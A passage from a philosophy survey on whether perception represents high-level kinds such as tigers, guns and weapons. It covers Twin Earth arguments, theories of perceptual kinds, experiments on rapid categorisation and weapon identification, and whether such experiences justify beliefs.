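Step 5 follows from the definition of phenomenal content. To reach the stronger conclusion that Ann's experience does not represent the animal as a tiger at all, the conservative must add the premise that experiences with the same phenomenal character always represent the same properties. *Appearance-Profile Fixation and Twin-Earth Arguments against High-Levelism* (Başoğlu 2026) includes this premise in its reconstruction of a similar argument about natural and built environments.

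Brogaard gives a version that doesn't need another planet. She starts from the principle that if an experience makes you conscious of a property, then any experience with the same phenomenal character would make anyone conscious of that property. To defend this, she imagines that the first human ever to be conscious of some property is conscious of it through an illusion. Because the illusion is inaccurate and has no evolutionary history behind it, she thinks only its phenomenal character can explain what it makes the person conscious of. She then observes that a liger (a lion-tiger cross) or a cleverly painted lion could give you an experience with the same phenomenal character as one you have when you look at a tiger. It is implausible that either experience makes you conscious of both tiger DNA and liger DNA. Brogaard concludes that the phenomenal character of seeing a tiger is too coarse-grained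 to make you conscious of tiger DNA in particular.

A liberal can reply that your experience misrepresents the painted lion as a tiger. Brogaard can't easily object, since her own defence of the principle assumes that an illusion can make someone conscious of a property. The reply is much less plausible for Twin Ann, who has lived among the lookalikes all her life. It would be strange if she misperceived them every time. Anyone who insisted that she did would also have to explain why her experience represents tigers, which she has never met, and why Ann's doesn't represent the lookalikes.

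Even if the argument works, it does not establish conservatism. Brogaard restricts it to kinds with an external nature, such as having tiger DNA, and grants that some high-level properties, such as being conscious or being a friend, do not seem to allow cases of this sort.

### Loosening the tie to phenomenal character

Many liberals would rather give up the premise that phenomenal character fixes everything an experience represents. In *Gist!*, Bayne (2016) argues that people can perceive a scene as natural at a glance. As Başoğlu recounts, Bayne considers a Twin Earth on which built environments look the way natural environments look here, and vice versa. Bayne replies that two people could have experiences with the same phenomenal character and still perceive different high-level properties. Siegel has made a similar reply to Prinz. On this view, Ann's experience could represent a tiger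 while Twin Ann's represents an animal of the other species, perhaps because they learned from different animals. On Putnam's similar view of words, "water" refers to H2O when Ann uses it and to a different liquid when Twin Ann does, even if neither knows any chemistry.

This reply is coherent, but it weakens the liberals' argument from pine trees. *Perceptual Content, Phenomenal Contrasts, and Externalism* argues that Twin Earth examples restrict which properties the method of phenomenal contrast can apply to. When Twin Ann learned to recognise the lookalikes, what it was like for her to see them changed in just the way that Ann's experience of tigers changed. So the change in Ann's experience is no evidence that she came to represent tigers in particular, rather than something that tigers and the lookalikes have in common. This helps conservatives less than it seems to, because the same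 paper extends the restrictions to some properties that everyone counts as low-level. If only phenomenal content can justify beliefs immediately, liberals who give this reply would also have to give up much of what they want in epistemology.

### Whether the duplicates must feel the same

Other philosophers would reject the first step. Intentionalists hold that the content of an experience wholly determines its phenomenal character. Prosser (2011), in *Affordances and Phenomenal Character in Spatial Perception*, describes how Twin Earth cases divide them. Some, the phenomenal externalists, think that phenomenal character can depend on a person's surroundings, so seeing a tiger might feel different to Ann than seeing a lookalike feels to Twin Ann. This is hard to accept here, since neither would notice if someone secretly swapped them.

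Başoğlu rejects the first step for another reason. He thinks that if conservatives merely stipulate that the two experiences have the same phenomenal character, liberals have no reason to grant it. To argue for it, conservatives need a principle for inferring what an experience is like from how things look. He proposes one for them, without claiming that any of them has endorsed it. Vision scientists have found that people can sort scenes at a glance from a few coarse features of an image, such as how open the scene is, which way its main lines run and how rough its texture is. The principle is that two experiences that match in this coarse look also match in their high-level phenomenal character.

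Başoğlu argues that liberals should reject this principle. Suppose someone replaces all the pines around a tree expert with plastic ones that have the same coarse look, and tells her about it. After a while she comes to see the trees as fake pines. According to the principle, what it is like for her hasn't changed. But Başoğlu thinks that an experience can present a property only if its phenomenal character is organised in a way that fits that property. For example, an experience of colour has to respect the fact that nothing looks both reddish and greenish at the same point. Similarly, a tree can't be both a pine and a cedar, and it can't be more or less of a pine, whereas an artifact can be both a decoration and a gift. So if the expert really did see the trees first as pines and later as artifacts, her experiences should differ in phenomenal character. He adds that liberals already describe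 other cases this way, such as the change in your experience when you see the same picture first as a vase and then as two faces.

These examples show that a liberal shouldn't accept the principle, but the argument about tigers doesn't depend on it. The tree expert has learned something, and the person looking at the vase has switched to another way of seeing it, so both perceivers have changed. Ann and Twin Ann need not differ in any such way. Coudray (2024), in *As High as Eyes Can See*, describes two women on Earth and Twin Earth who look at apples and "twin-apples", and stipulates that they are physically alike and have had exactly matching experiences all their lives. If we say the same about Ann and Twin Ann, the first step follows from the common assumption that phenomenal character depends only on what happens inside a person. Başoğlu fairly criticises Bayne's example for leaving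 people's internal states unspecified, but the tiger example can specify them.

### Guns and weapons

Cutting open a plastic lemon shows that it isn't a lemon, but examining an artifact inside and out may not reveal its kind. A piece of scrap that happened to end up shaped like a corkscrew could be just like one inside and out and still not be one. As Cavedon-Taylor explains, an artifact's kind may depend on its function, its maker's intention and the society in which people made it and use it. You can see that a cup is to the left of a plate because both are in view, but when you look at a doorknob, you can't see its maker or the conventions surrounding doorknobs. He therefore regards artifact kinds as no less hidden than natural kinds.

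That may be too pessimistic, because you can often see what a thing can be used for. You can see that a chair is the right height and shape for sitting on, even if you can't see what the carpenter intended. So when liberals say that people see artifacts as artifacts, it matters whether they mean that people see the maker's purpose or what the thing can now do. An ordinary working gun on a table can do what its maker intended, and liberals and conservatives can agree that your experience of it is accurate.

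If the object is a film-prop replica that could never fire, the case is like the plastic lemon. A liberal about guns should say that your experience is inaccurate, while a conservative should say that only your judgement is.

A real gun that can't fire because someone has removed the firing pin is a harder case for liberals. It is still a gun, going by what its maker intended. Your experience is accurate if it represents the object as a gun in that sense, but inaccurate if it represents the object as able to shoot. Liberals who disagree about which of these it represents can't settle the matter by comparing what it is like to see a disabled gun and a working one, because both look the same. They can't easily settle it by looking at how you learned to recognise guns either, since nearly all the guns you learned from were both made for shooting and able to shoot. Conservatives don't face this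 question, because they can say that your experience is accurate whichever of these objects is on the table.

Whether something is a weapon can also depend on how people use it or intend to use it. When a kitchen knife is lying on a chopping board, a liberal can say that you accurately see it as a knife, and perhaps as something for cutting. A conservative will say that you see a long, shiny object with a certain shape. Neither has any reason to say that you see a weapon. Then someone picks up the knife and raises it at another person. If a weapon is a thing made for fighting, the knife still isn't one. But in the more relevant sense, a weapon is anything that someone is using or intends to use to hurt people, and the knife has just become one, though its shape and colour haven't changed.

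What you see has changed, since the knife is now in the air and pointing at someone. Conservatives can allow for this, because Siegel and Byrne include spatial relations and motion among the properties that the thin view admits. Conservatives should say that you see a knife-shaped object moving in a certain way, and that you judge it to be a weapon. A liberal could say that you see it as a weapon. But if two actors rehearsing a scene made exactly the same movements, with no intention of hurting each other, this liberal would have to say that your experience was inaccurate, even though you saw every movement correctly.

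Liberals have a better option. If people can see what others intend, as Helton argues, you might see one person as attacking another and infer that the knife is a weapon. Your experience of the rehearsal would still be inaccurate, but the error would be about the people, which is where the two scenes differ. This option is also better because weapons have no typical look. Guns look alike enough that you can learn to recognise most of them by sight, but rifles, grenades, broken bottles and poisoned drinks don't look alike, and most bottles and drinks aren't weapons. However much you practised, you couldn't learn to pick out the weapons by sight unless you also knew what people were doing with them.

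A liberal could still appeal to an account that Cavedon-Taylor describes, on which seeing an object's colour and shape activates a concept, and your experience then attributes the kind to the object. If seeing a tomato can activate the concept of a tomato, seeing a raised knife can presumably activate the concept of a weapon. But the more easily concepts can enter experience this way, the harder it is to say why this counts as seeing the knife as a weapon and not just quickly thinking that it is one.

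### Perceptual kinds

Some philosophers think that vision sorts things into kinds, but not the kinds that biologists or engineers care about. Jack Lyons defends such a view in *Clades, Capgras, and Perceptual Kinds* (2005). For Lyons, a perceptual kind is a class of things that occupies a convex region of a space in which each point is a way something could look, and more similar looks are closer together. A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. So if two animals fall within the dog region, any animal with a look between theirs does too.

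Lyons holds that your perception can represent something as having a property only if the things with that property are exactly the members of one of your perceptual kinds. Being a dog or a chair meets this condition for most people, and being a particular species of warbler meets it for expert birdwatchers, but being dangerous or familiar meets it for nobody. Coudray reports that Lyons also excludes water and Siegel's example, pine trees, because their instances either look too different from one another or look too much like other things.

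"Gun" does fairly well on this test. It may be too broad, because a pistol and a field gun look so different, but "pistol" should pass for anyone who has seen a few. "Weapon" fails because any convex region that included both pistols and clubs would also include many harmless things with looks in between, such as hammers and electric drills. A kitchen knife used as a weapon also looks the same as many that have never been used as one. Someone might suggest that a person raising a knife has a distinctive look. That could make "brandishing" a perceptual kind, but not "weapon", because actors can brandish knives too.

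Lookalikes create a difficulty for Lyons. A perfect model dog would fall within the dog region, so not everything in that region would be a dog. Taken strictly, his test would then exclude "dog" and, because of replicas, "pistol". He could avoid this by counting only the things that people normally come across, but he would then have to say what counts as normal, since most of the pistols in a shop that sells film props are fakes.

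Skrzypulec, in *Perceptual Kinds as Supervening Sortals*, avoids this problem by denying that perceptual kinds are biological kinds. He imagines an aunt who listens to a canary every morning and to an exact robotic replica every evening. If you know her habits, you will judge correctly each time whether the bird is real. But Skrzypulec argues that both times your visual system matches what you see with the same kind of pattern, stored from earlier canaries. In his view, the perceptual kind you represent something as belonging to changes only if the low-level properties you represent it as having change too. Being a living animal isn't like this, since a stuffed animal can look just like a living one.

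Skrzypulec also denies that a perceptual kind is just a shape, which challenges Byrne as well. You can recognise a wolf from the side or from the front of its head, though the shapes you see from these two angles have very little in common. Byrne might say that you represent the same three-dimensional shape both times. Skrzypulec replies that you couldn't work out the shape of a wolf's body from its face unless you had already recognised it as a wolf. A conservative could instead say that you represent the property of having any one of a long list of shapes. Skrzypulec thinks this property would not be low-level, because you can't tell from what you currently see which other shapes are on the list.

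According to Skrzypulec, these properties are kinds because they affect which changes a thing can undergo and still count as the same thing. When people see two pictures in quick succession, they often see one object moving by the shortest route between its two positions. But if the pictures show someone's arm on either side of their body, people see the arm go around the body, not through it. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues asked people to track several moving objects among distractors. People did better when the targets and distractors belonged to different categories, such as mammals and birds, but this advantage disappeared when the pictures were upside down.

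This gives a clear reason to treat "gun" and "weapon" differently. If you melt down a gun, it no longer exists. When the attacker puts down the knife, it stops being a weapon but is still the same knife. So "weapon", in the sense that depends on use, is not a kind in Skrzypulec's sense. "Gun" could be one if it covers replicas. He suggests that vision may represent some artifact kinds by representing what people can do with the object, which will change only when the object's spatial properties change. That is plausible for chairs, because a missing seat is easy to see, but less plausible for guns, because a missing firing pin makes no visible difference. He should say that people see the broken gun as belonging to the same perceptual kind as the working one, and that they are mistaken if they also see it as able to shoot.

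### Aspects and schematization

Coudray gives the most detailed account of how vision could represent kinds of this sort. He calls the process "schematization". The visual system first prioritizes some features of what you see, such as shape over colour. It then activates stored memories of things similar in those respects. As a result, you see the object as having an "aspect", such as the apple aspect. Gauker (2017), in *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, likewise explains seeing-as in terms of similarity, without appealing to concepts.

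Memory is essential to Coudray's account. A beginner might happen to attend to an X-ray exactly as an experienced radiologist does. Coudray denies that the beginner would then see a tumour aspect, because the beginner has no memories of tumours to activate. He uses this case against Madeleine Ransom, who holds that experts see high-level properties because they have learned to give certain features more weight.

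According to Coudray, an apple aspect represents an object as belonging to a group of things with similar surfaces, which includes plastic apples. So if you see a plastic apple as having the apple aspect, your experience is accurate. The same goes for both women in his Twin Earth example. Experiences of aspects can be inaccurate, as when you see an orange in a dark cupboard as having the apple aspect. They can also be more or less accurate, because similarity comes in degrees. Coudray concludes that vision can't represent natural kinds or functions, since both depend on what lies beneath the surface.

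Coudray calls this view a moderate liberalism, but a conservative may question how liberal it is. Brogaard argues that a tiger's distinctive look is only a collection of lower-level properties, so seeing that look would not be seeing a kind. Coudray's best reply is that two people could see the same colours and shapes in a face while only one of them sees it as looking like Donald Trump, because the other has never seen him. This shows that the two people differ in some way, but they might differ only in which shapes they remember, and the likeness to Trump is still a matter of shape and colour.

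Coudray's verdict on plastic apples is also open to question. He says a monkey that grabs one and tries to eat it is behaving rationally and sees it accurately. But he accepts that what matters to the monkey is whether the thing is an apple, since a plastic one won't feed it. If a perceptual state gets its content from its function, as Dretske thought, one could argue that the monkey's state is for finding fruit and so misrepresents the plastic apple. Coudray rejects theories on which the use of a perceptual state determines its content because he thinks they are at least as controversial as liberalism. That is a reason not to rest a case for liberalism on them, but it doesn't show that they are false.

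The same disagreement arises about the gun. On Coudray's account, the working gun, the replica and the gun with no firing pin can all have the gun aspect, and you see all of them accurately. The knife has the knife aspect both on the chopping board and in the attacker's hand. Someone who thinks that vision represents what matters to the perceiver will object that people learn to spot guns because guns can kill them, so an experience of a replica as a gun is inaccurate. The same reasoning would favour seeing the raised knife as a weapon, since that matters just as much, but weapons have no common look that the visual system could use to identify them.

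## Experiments on how kinds are recognised

Psychologists can measure how fast people sort what they see into kinds, and what makes them slower or less accurate. These measurements support liberalism about kinds only if the sorting happens in perception rather than in a quick judgement afterwards. Perception must also represent the category itself, not just the shapes and textures its members usually have.

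An experiment can control for judgement but not for simple visual features, or the reverse. If your brain responds differently to animals and tools almost as soon as you see them, judgement has had little time to intervene, but your brain may only be responding to curved outlines. If you can tell a snake from a rope coiled in the same shape, you aren't going by outline alone, but you may be relying on judgement. For brain imaging, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck recommend looking for effects of category that remain once researchers have accounted for visual features. That seems a sensible standard for behavioural experiments too.

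### Categorising at a glance

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen before, for 20 milliseconds each, and asked them to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. People were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. Reaction time includes the time taken to make the response, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, activity at the front of the head began to differ between trials with and without an animal. The researchers concluded that the visual processing needed for the task takes less than 150 milliseconds.

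A similar difference appears at about the same time when people look for means of transport, so the effect is not specific to animals. This matters for artifacts because evolution could have given people a detector for animals but not one for cars. People don't need language for this kind of recognition either, since monkeys can do it too. *Ultra-rapid visual categorisation of natural scenes* (Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues) reports that monkeys and humans both detect animals or food in new photographs with 90–94% accuracy.

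A briefly shown picture can keep affecting the visual system after it disappears, so researchers often follow it with a "mask", a second image that interrupts processing. In *The time course of visual processing*, people again looked for animals, and the researchers varied the delay before the mask. Accuracy rose with the delay but levelled off at about 40–60 milliseconds.

In 2014, Mary Potter and colleagues reported that people could detect the meaning of pictures shown for as little as 13 milliseconds. They showed sequences of six or twelve pictures and asked whether a sequence had included, say, a smiling couple. People did better than chance even when they learned what to look for only after the sequence had ended. Each picture was supposed to mask the one before it, but two years later John Maguire and Piers Howe objected that some of the pictures had large smooth areas, which make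 poor masks, so parts of the previous picture may have lingered. They repeated the experiment with better masks and found no evidence that people could detect meaning at 27 milliseconds or less. The 13-millisecond figure is therefore doubtful. Thorpe's result doesn't depend on it, because he measured how long the brain takes to respond to a picture, not how briefly a picture can be shown and still be recognised.

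Shevlin, in *The Varieties of Categorization and the Perception-Cognition Debate*, puts more weight on a 2005 experiment by Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher. They showed people pictures for between 17 and 200 milliseconds. In one task people had to say whether a picture contained an object or only a texture, in another whether it contained a car, and in a third whether a dog was a German shepherd. People recognised a category such as car as quickly and accurately as they detected an object, but they took longer to identify the breed. Shevlin takes this to suggest that some categorisation doesn't depend on an inference from what we have already perceived. But equal speed doesn't show that detecting and categorising are the same process. Michael Mack and colleagues later found that turning pictures upside down or degrading them made it harder to categorise objects but not to detect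 them.

These results count against the view that people recognise kinds by slow, deliberate judgement. They count less clearly against the view that people do it by the fast "System 1" thoughts that Helton suggests conservatives should appeal to, since nobody has established how soon such a thought can begin. They also do little to show that people's visual systems represent the category, because someone who knows they are looking for animals can prepare to respond to fur, legs, or whatever else tends to distinguish photographs of animals from other photographs.

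### Textures that look like no particular thing

The ventral stream is the brain pathway that runs from early visual areas to areas that respond to objects. Some parts of it respond more to pictures of animals and others more to pictures of inanimate objects. *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream* (Long, Yu and Konkle, 2018) investigates how much of this pattern remains when people can't tell what they are looking at.

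Long and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps a picture's local texture and coarse form but removes its clear contours and three-dimensional shape. People can't tell what the resulting "texforms" depict. Yet texforms made from pictures of animals and objects produced the same large-scale pattern of brain activity as the original pictures, along the whole ventral stream. Measures of curvature predicted the responses well, and so did the intermediate layers of an artificial neural network. Long and colleagues conclude that coarse texture and form account for a substantial part of the pattern, even when people don't recognise the objects.

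So a brain area that responds more to pictures of tigers than to pictures of teapots may not represent tigers, or even animals. But texforms don't show that it represents only curvature. The visual system uses shading to work out depth, and nobody concludes that it represents shading instead of depth. It might likewise use curvature to work out whether something is an animal. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* notes that people given only features of this sort can still tell animals from inanimate objects better than chance. A liberal could explain this by saying that texforms look faintly animal-like to them, while a conservative could say that they see something curvy and guess.

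In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen varied whether objects were animate while closely matching their shape and low-level features. Some brain areas still responded more strongly to the animate objects and others to the inanimate ones, even when the objects were individually matched. Bracci and colleagues ask for this sort of residual effect. But the experiment used fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow over several seconds, long enough for a person to recognise the object, think about it and send signals back to visual areas. The experiment therefore separates category from visual features better than it separates perception from judgement.

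Infants are useful here because very young ones presumably make few judgements about animals. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, a 2026 imaging study, compared patterns of brain activity with a model that divides things only into animate and inanimate, after controlling for four perceptual features. The correlation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The distinction is therefore present at two months, but only weakly, and the four features may not capture everything that texforms preserve.

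### One image seen as a dog or as a boot

Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, use a cleverer way of matching features. They used an image-generating model to make "visual anagrams", pictures that look like one thing upright and another when rotated, so both images in a pair have the same pixels. The pairs were dog and boot, duck and airplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat.

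In their first two experiments, participants saw five of these images for a second and, after a three-second gap, had to find the one that had changed. Nobody had mentioned animacy to them, but they were more accurate when an animal had replaced an object, or the reverse, than when the new image was of the same sort as the old one. The difference was 3.7 percentage points in one experiment and 4.7 in the other.

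The remaining experiments used visual search, in which participants saw a target and then looked for it among other images. In two experiments, they found an animal among objects, or an object among animals, 108 and 124 milliseconds faster than when the images were all animals or all objects. When they only had to say whether the target was present, the advantage was 94 and 79 milliseconds.

Rotating a picture changes some of its low-level features, so Boger and Firestone also ran the search task with silhouettes. Each silhouette was the image's convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. With 145 participants, the full pictures gave an advantage of 76 milliseconds, while the silhouettes gave one of 2 milliseconds, which was not significant. In a final experiment, they replaced the pictures with words such as "dog" and "boot". The words gave no advantage, while the pictures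 gave one of 114 milliseconds. Boger and Firestone conclude that the visual system represents animacy itself.

The editors of eLife, which published the study, called the evidence solid but thought this conclusion should be tempered, because the arrangement of parts or broader differences in meaning might contribute. A reviewer pointed out that a square turned 45 degrees becomes a diamond, so the same lines can look like a different shape. Byrne could use this to defend his gestalts, saying that the picture has a dog-like overall shape in one orientation and a boot-like one in the other. He would also have to explain why the dog is easier to confuse with a rabbit than the boot is, but he could say that dogs and rabbits both have a head with eyes at one end. Similarities like that are hard to exclude with only six pairs of images.

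Davis (2026), in *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, found a confound in an earlier study by Boger and Firestone. In that study, people judged which of two images was larger on the screen, and were slower when the larger image showed something that is small in real life, such as a rabbit beside a horse. The images were visual anagrams, which show a different thing when rotated, so the rabbit became an elephant. Davis noticed that in every anagram, the rotation that turned the small thing into the large one also raised the image's centre of mass. He made silhouettes based on the outlines of four of the five pairs and tested 32 people, excluding one for responding unusually slowly. The other 31 were still slower when the larger silhouette had the lower centre of mass, though the effect was smaller than the original one. The centre of mass may therefore explain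 part of the original effect.

The silhouettes in the animacy study partly address this worry. But a convex hull fills in the gaps between an animal's legs and loses other details that Davis's outlines kept, so it doesn't test every aspect of shape that rotation might alter.

It is also unclear how far the search results rule out judgement. People may get from a picture of a dog to the thought of an animal faster than from the printed word, so words might give no advantage even if thought were responsible for the effect. Boger and Firestone also kept the number of images the same within each version of the task. Varying it would have let them test whether animacy draws attention to the target or people just reject each wrong image faster once they look at it.

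Even on the most favourable reading, the experiments concern a very broad category. All the animate things were natural and all the inanimate ones were man-made, and Boger and Firestone accept that the distinction between natural and man-made might be the one that matters. A liberal about artifacts would welcome that result, but seeing something as man-made is much less specific than seeing it as a gun. The displays also used pictures of animals rather than real ones. A picture of a dog can have Coudray's dog aspect as well as a real dog can, so a preference for dog-like pictures doesn't show whether vision represents dogs or things that look like them.

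### Adaptation and rivalry

In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block proposes a more direct way to tell perception from judgement, using markers that he takes to be characteristic of perception. One is adaptation. If you stare at a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it, they seem to drift upwards. Another is rivalry. If each of your eyes sees a different picture, you usually see the two pictures in turn rather than a blend. A third is pop-out, as when a red dot stands out among green ones however many green ones there are. Thoughts don't seem to show these effects, so if people's responses to a category do, Block counts that as evidence that they perceive the category.

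He emphasizes an experiment on facial expressions by Andrea Butler and colleagues. After people had looked at an angry face for a while, an ambiguous face looked more fearful to them, and after a fearful face it looked angrier. Angry voices and words had no such effect. If the effect came merely from thinking about anger, it is hard to see why a face would produce it and a word wouldn't.

Michelle Greene and Aude Oliva found something similar for scenes in 2010. After seeing a rapid stream of open landscapes, for instance, people were more likely to judge a new scene to be closed. Adapting to openness also changed how they sorted scenes into basic categories. The effects persisted when the new scene appeared in a different part of the visual field, so adaptation to simple local features is an unlikely explanation. But openness is part of a scene's coarse look, and a conservative can say that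 people adapt to that look and that this changes their judgements about the category.

Adaptation can therefore help with the question about judgement, but it leaves the question about features open. Even the question about judgement isn't always settled, because someone who has seen fifty angry faces may become reluctant to call another one angry. The best reply comes from research on causation. In 2013, Martin Rolfs and colleagues showed people many collisions in which one disc seemed to launch another. Afterwards people saw fewer launches in ambiguous displays, but mainly when the display fell on the same part of the retina. A change in someone's willingness to use the word "launch" should not depend on where the display falls on the retina. If the result is sound, it supports liberalism about causation, but not about artifacts such as guns or natural kinds such as tigers.

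Researchers disagree about how much of this adaptation is real, and they argue most about number. After staring at a patch with many dots, people report fewer dots in a patch that later appears in the same place, and many psychologists concluded that people can adapt to number itself. Since 2024, Sami Yousif, Sam Clarke and Elizabeth Brannon have argued that the visual system filters out items that stay the same, so that some of the later dots become less visible. Defenders of number adaptation replied, and Yousif, Clarke and Brannon published a rebuttal in 2025. If the three are right, an aftereffect can seem to concern a high-level property when its source is something simpler. It wouldn't follow that adaptation to expressions or to causation is also an artefact, since their explanation relies on particular dots staying in the same place.

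### Whether perception uses concepts

Block thinks that perceptual categories are not concepts, but Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn disagree, based on evidence of fast categorisation. Mandelbaum accepts Fodor's view that vision is a module. He thinks this module must recognise basic categories, such as dogs and cars, by itself, because people recognise them so quickly. But its output is also immediately available to thought, since people can match what they see to a verbal instruction such as "smiling couple". He infers that the output already contains concepts. Quilty-Dunn agrees that perception produces conceptual representations, but he thinks it produces picture-like ones as well.

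The argument doesn't depend on Potter's 13-millisecond result, because Thorpe's results are also fast enough to support it. Its weaker step is the inference that vision itself produces concepts because people can match pictures with words. The word "animal" and the photograph must activate the same concept at some stage, but Block can say that vision produces a nonconceptual category, which then activates the concept very quickly. A reaction time measures the whole sequence, so we can't tell from it where the concept appears.

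In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal defend another kind of conceptual content. They think that perceiving a colour or shape involves a "mental quality", a property of your mental state that lets you distinguish that colour or shape from others. On their account, this quality represents the colour or shape, and it needn't be conscious. To see a dog as a dog, they think you need both suitable mental qualities and the concept of a dog, with the same content that the concept has in thought.

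They attribute to Burnston the alternative view that seeing a dog as a dog is just having a cluster of such qualities. They reply that perceiving that there is a dog differs from perceiving a collection of qualities that could go with a dog, as when you see a dog mannequin. Only the first would license the thought that a mammal is present. They also think the clusters vary too much from one dog to another. Finally, they doubt that a cluster of visual qualities could explain why, if you see something as a train, you often expect to hear a train too.

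One objection is that perception doesn't respond to beliefs as thoughts do. A pile of laundry in a dark corner can go on looking like a horse even when you know it isn't one. Berger and Rosenthal answer that the mental qualities keep inclining you to apply the concept of a horse, because they depend on your senses and not on what you believe. Block objects that if perception had conceptual content, it should sometimes have the logical structure of thought, but nobody can see a thing as being round if red. Berger and Rosenthal reply that mental qualities can't represent conditionals or negations, which restricts the concepts that can combine with them.

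Block also notes that babies can distinguish colours but fail many tasks that seem to require colour concepts. Berger and Rosenthal can easily accept this, because on their view discriminating colours needs no concepts. They would need a different explanation for the two-month-olds whose brains distinguish animals from objects. They would have to say either that these infants are responding to a cluster of low-level properties or that they have a rudimentary concept of an animal. Berger and Rosenthal might allow the latter, since they think philosophers have set the standard for having a concept too high.

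It is hard to see what experiment could decide between Berger and Rosenthal and a conservative who says that you see a shape and then judge that it is a dog. Berger and Rosenthal answer that the concept in perception is more closely tied to the mental quality than a later belief would be. But they also allow you to see something as a desk that belonged to a particular person, and say that its previous ownership is then an aspect of how you see it. Conservatives would agree that people can conceptualise a desk in that way but deny that this is perception. Berger and Rosenthal's main reason for calling it perception is that we ordinarily talk about seeing dogs as dogs, and conservatives can accept such talk, as the first section noted.

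### Tools mistaken for guns

Keith Payne's weapon identification task, introduced in 2001, comes closest to the example of the stranger. *The Weapons Identification Task* describes the standard version, in which a Black or a White face appears for 200 milliseconds. A picture of a gun or a tool immediately replaces it for another 200 milliseconds, and then a mask covers the picture until the participant answers "gun" or "tool". *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* reports that Payne's pictures showed six guns and six tools, such as a wrench. In that later study, the experimenters told participants to ignore the faces.

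When participants could take their time, they seldom made mistakes, but according to *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, they identified guns faster and tools more slowly after Black faces than after White ones. When Payne then made people respond within half a second, they made many more errors and more often called a tool a gun after a Black face than after a White one.

Payne analysed the errors with a method called process dissociation. It assumes that on some proportion of trials, *C*, a participant succeeds in answering according to the object. On the rest, the participant falls back on an automatic tendency and says "gun" with probability *A*. This gives two equations:

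P("gun" when the object is a gun) = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *A*

P("gun" when the object is a tool) = (1 − *C*) × *A*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *C*, and *A* can then be calculated. Suppose that after Black faces someone says "gun" to 80% of the guns and 30% of the tools. Then *C* is 0.5 and *A* is 0.6. If the figures are 75% and 25% after White faces, *C* is still 0.5 but *A* falls to 0.5. Payne found a pattern of this kind, with the race of the face affecting the automatic tendency. The deadline reduced control.

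We can't tell from these estimates how the tool looked to the participant. A Black face might have made a wrench look briefly like a gun, or the participant might have seen the wrench as a wrench but pressed the wrong key. Either possibility would raise *A*.

In 2005, Payne, Yujiro Shimizu and Larry Jacoby tried to separate these explanations by asking for two answers on each trial. Participants first answered under a deadline, and could then answer again with no time pressure. If the tool had looked like a gun to them, they should have given the same wrong answer twice. Their first answers showed the usual bias, but they generally knew when they had made a mistake and corrected it, and the bias disappeared in their second answers. In the standard procedure the object disappears well before the deadline, so participants had to rely on what they had already seen to correct themselves.

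The most natural conclusion is that the tool usually didn't look like a gun, and that participants had seen enough to identify it but failed to control a hasty response. The tool could still have looked like a gun for a fraction of a second, until further processing corrected the impression, and the second answer would have come too late to detect this. The objects were also in plain view on a screen. People have much less information to correct themselves with on a dark street, and their expectations might then affect how things look. It would be a separate question whether such an experience could still justify a belief.

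The follow-up doesn't favour conservatives over liberals. A liberal can say that participants saw the wrench as a wrench all along, while a conservative can say that they saw its shape and needed a little longer to judge what it was. But liberals shouldn't use Payne's errors as examples of experiences that misrepresent a tool as a gun, because the tool may never have looked like a gun to participants who took it for one and realised their mistake an instant later.

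## How an experience of a kind could justify a belief about it

Even if your glimpse of the stranger's hand represented a gun, it wouldn't follow that the glimpse gave you a good reason to believe there was one. It would follow if we added Experience to Belief, the principle from Silins introduced earlier, on which seeing the object as a gun would give you immediate, though defeasible, justification to believe that it was one. You wouldn't also need justification for believing that things with that outline are usually guns.

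Foundationalists think that our justified beliefs about our surroundings all rest on beliefs that experience justifies immediately. Traditional foundationalists allow only beliefs about our own current states of mind into this foundation. Moderate foundationalists add beliefs about the colours, shapes and locations of things. Critics have long objected that even the moderate foundation is too narrow to support everything we believe about the world. If Experience to Belief is true and liberals are right about content, the foundation could also include beliefs about kinds, causes and other people's minds. Silins calls this view "generous" foundationalism and thinks it much more promising, though he allows that even this foundation might be too narrow.

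Liberals can't derive this result from the content of experience alone. Crispin Wright and Stewart Cohen can accept that experiences represent colours, but they deny that experiences immediately justify any beliefs about our surroundings, even beliefs about colours. Experience to Belief therefore needs an argument.

### Taking an experience at face value

Whether your justification for a belief is immediate depends on what else the justification relies on, not on whether you consciously inferred the belief. Silins, for example, believed without conscious inference that his friend hadn't watched an unopened set of films, but his justification wasn't immediate. One argument for immediate justification therefore fails. It holds that if your experience represents a gun, your justification for believing there is a gun must be immediate, because you can come to that justified belief without conscious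 inference.

He then considers an improved version, the "face value" argument:

1. If your experiences have high-level contents, you can form justified high-level beliefs without conscious inference, by taking the experiences at face value.
2. If you can form a justified belief in this way, the experience gives you immediate justification for it.
3. So if your experiences have high-level contents, they give you immediate justification for high-level beliefs.

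This deals with the films, since if you take your experience of the set at face value, you learn only that it is in its wrapping. But "at face value" is ambiguous. If you can take an experience at face value while relying on background beliefs, the second premise is false. If taking it at face value means relying on no background beliefs, the first premise assumes something that Wright and Cohen would dispute.

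Silins therefore concludes only that if experiences have high-level contents and immediately justify some beliefs, then they immediately justify some high-level beliefs. Suppose you think that your glimpse immediately justified you in believing that the object was dark. If the glimpse also represented the object as a gun, you need a reason to deny that it immediately justified you in believing that the object was a gun.

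### Contents that consciousness does not fix

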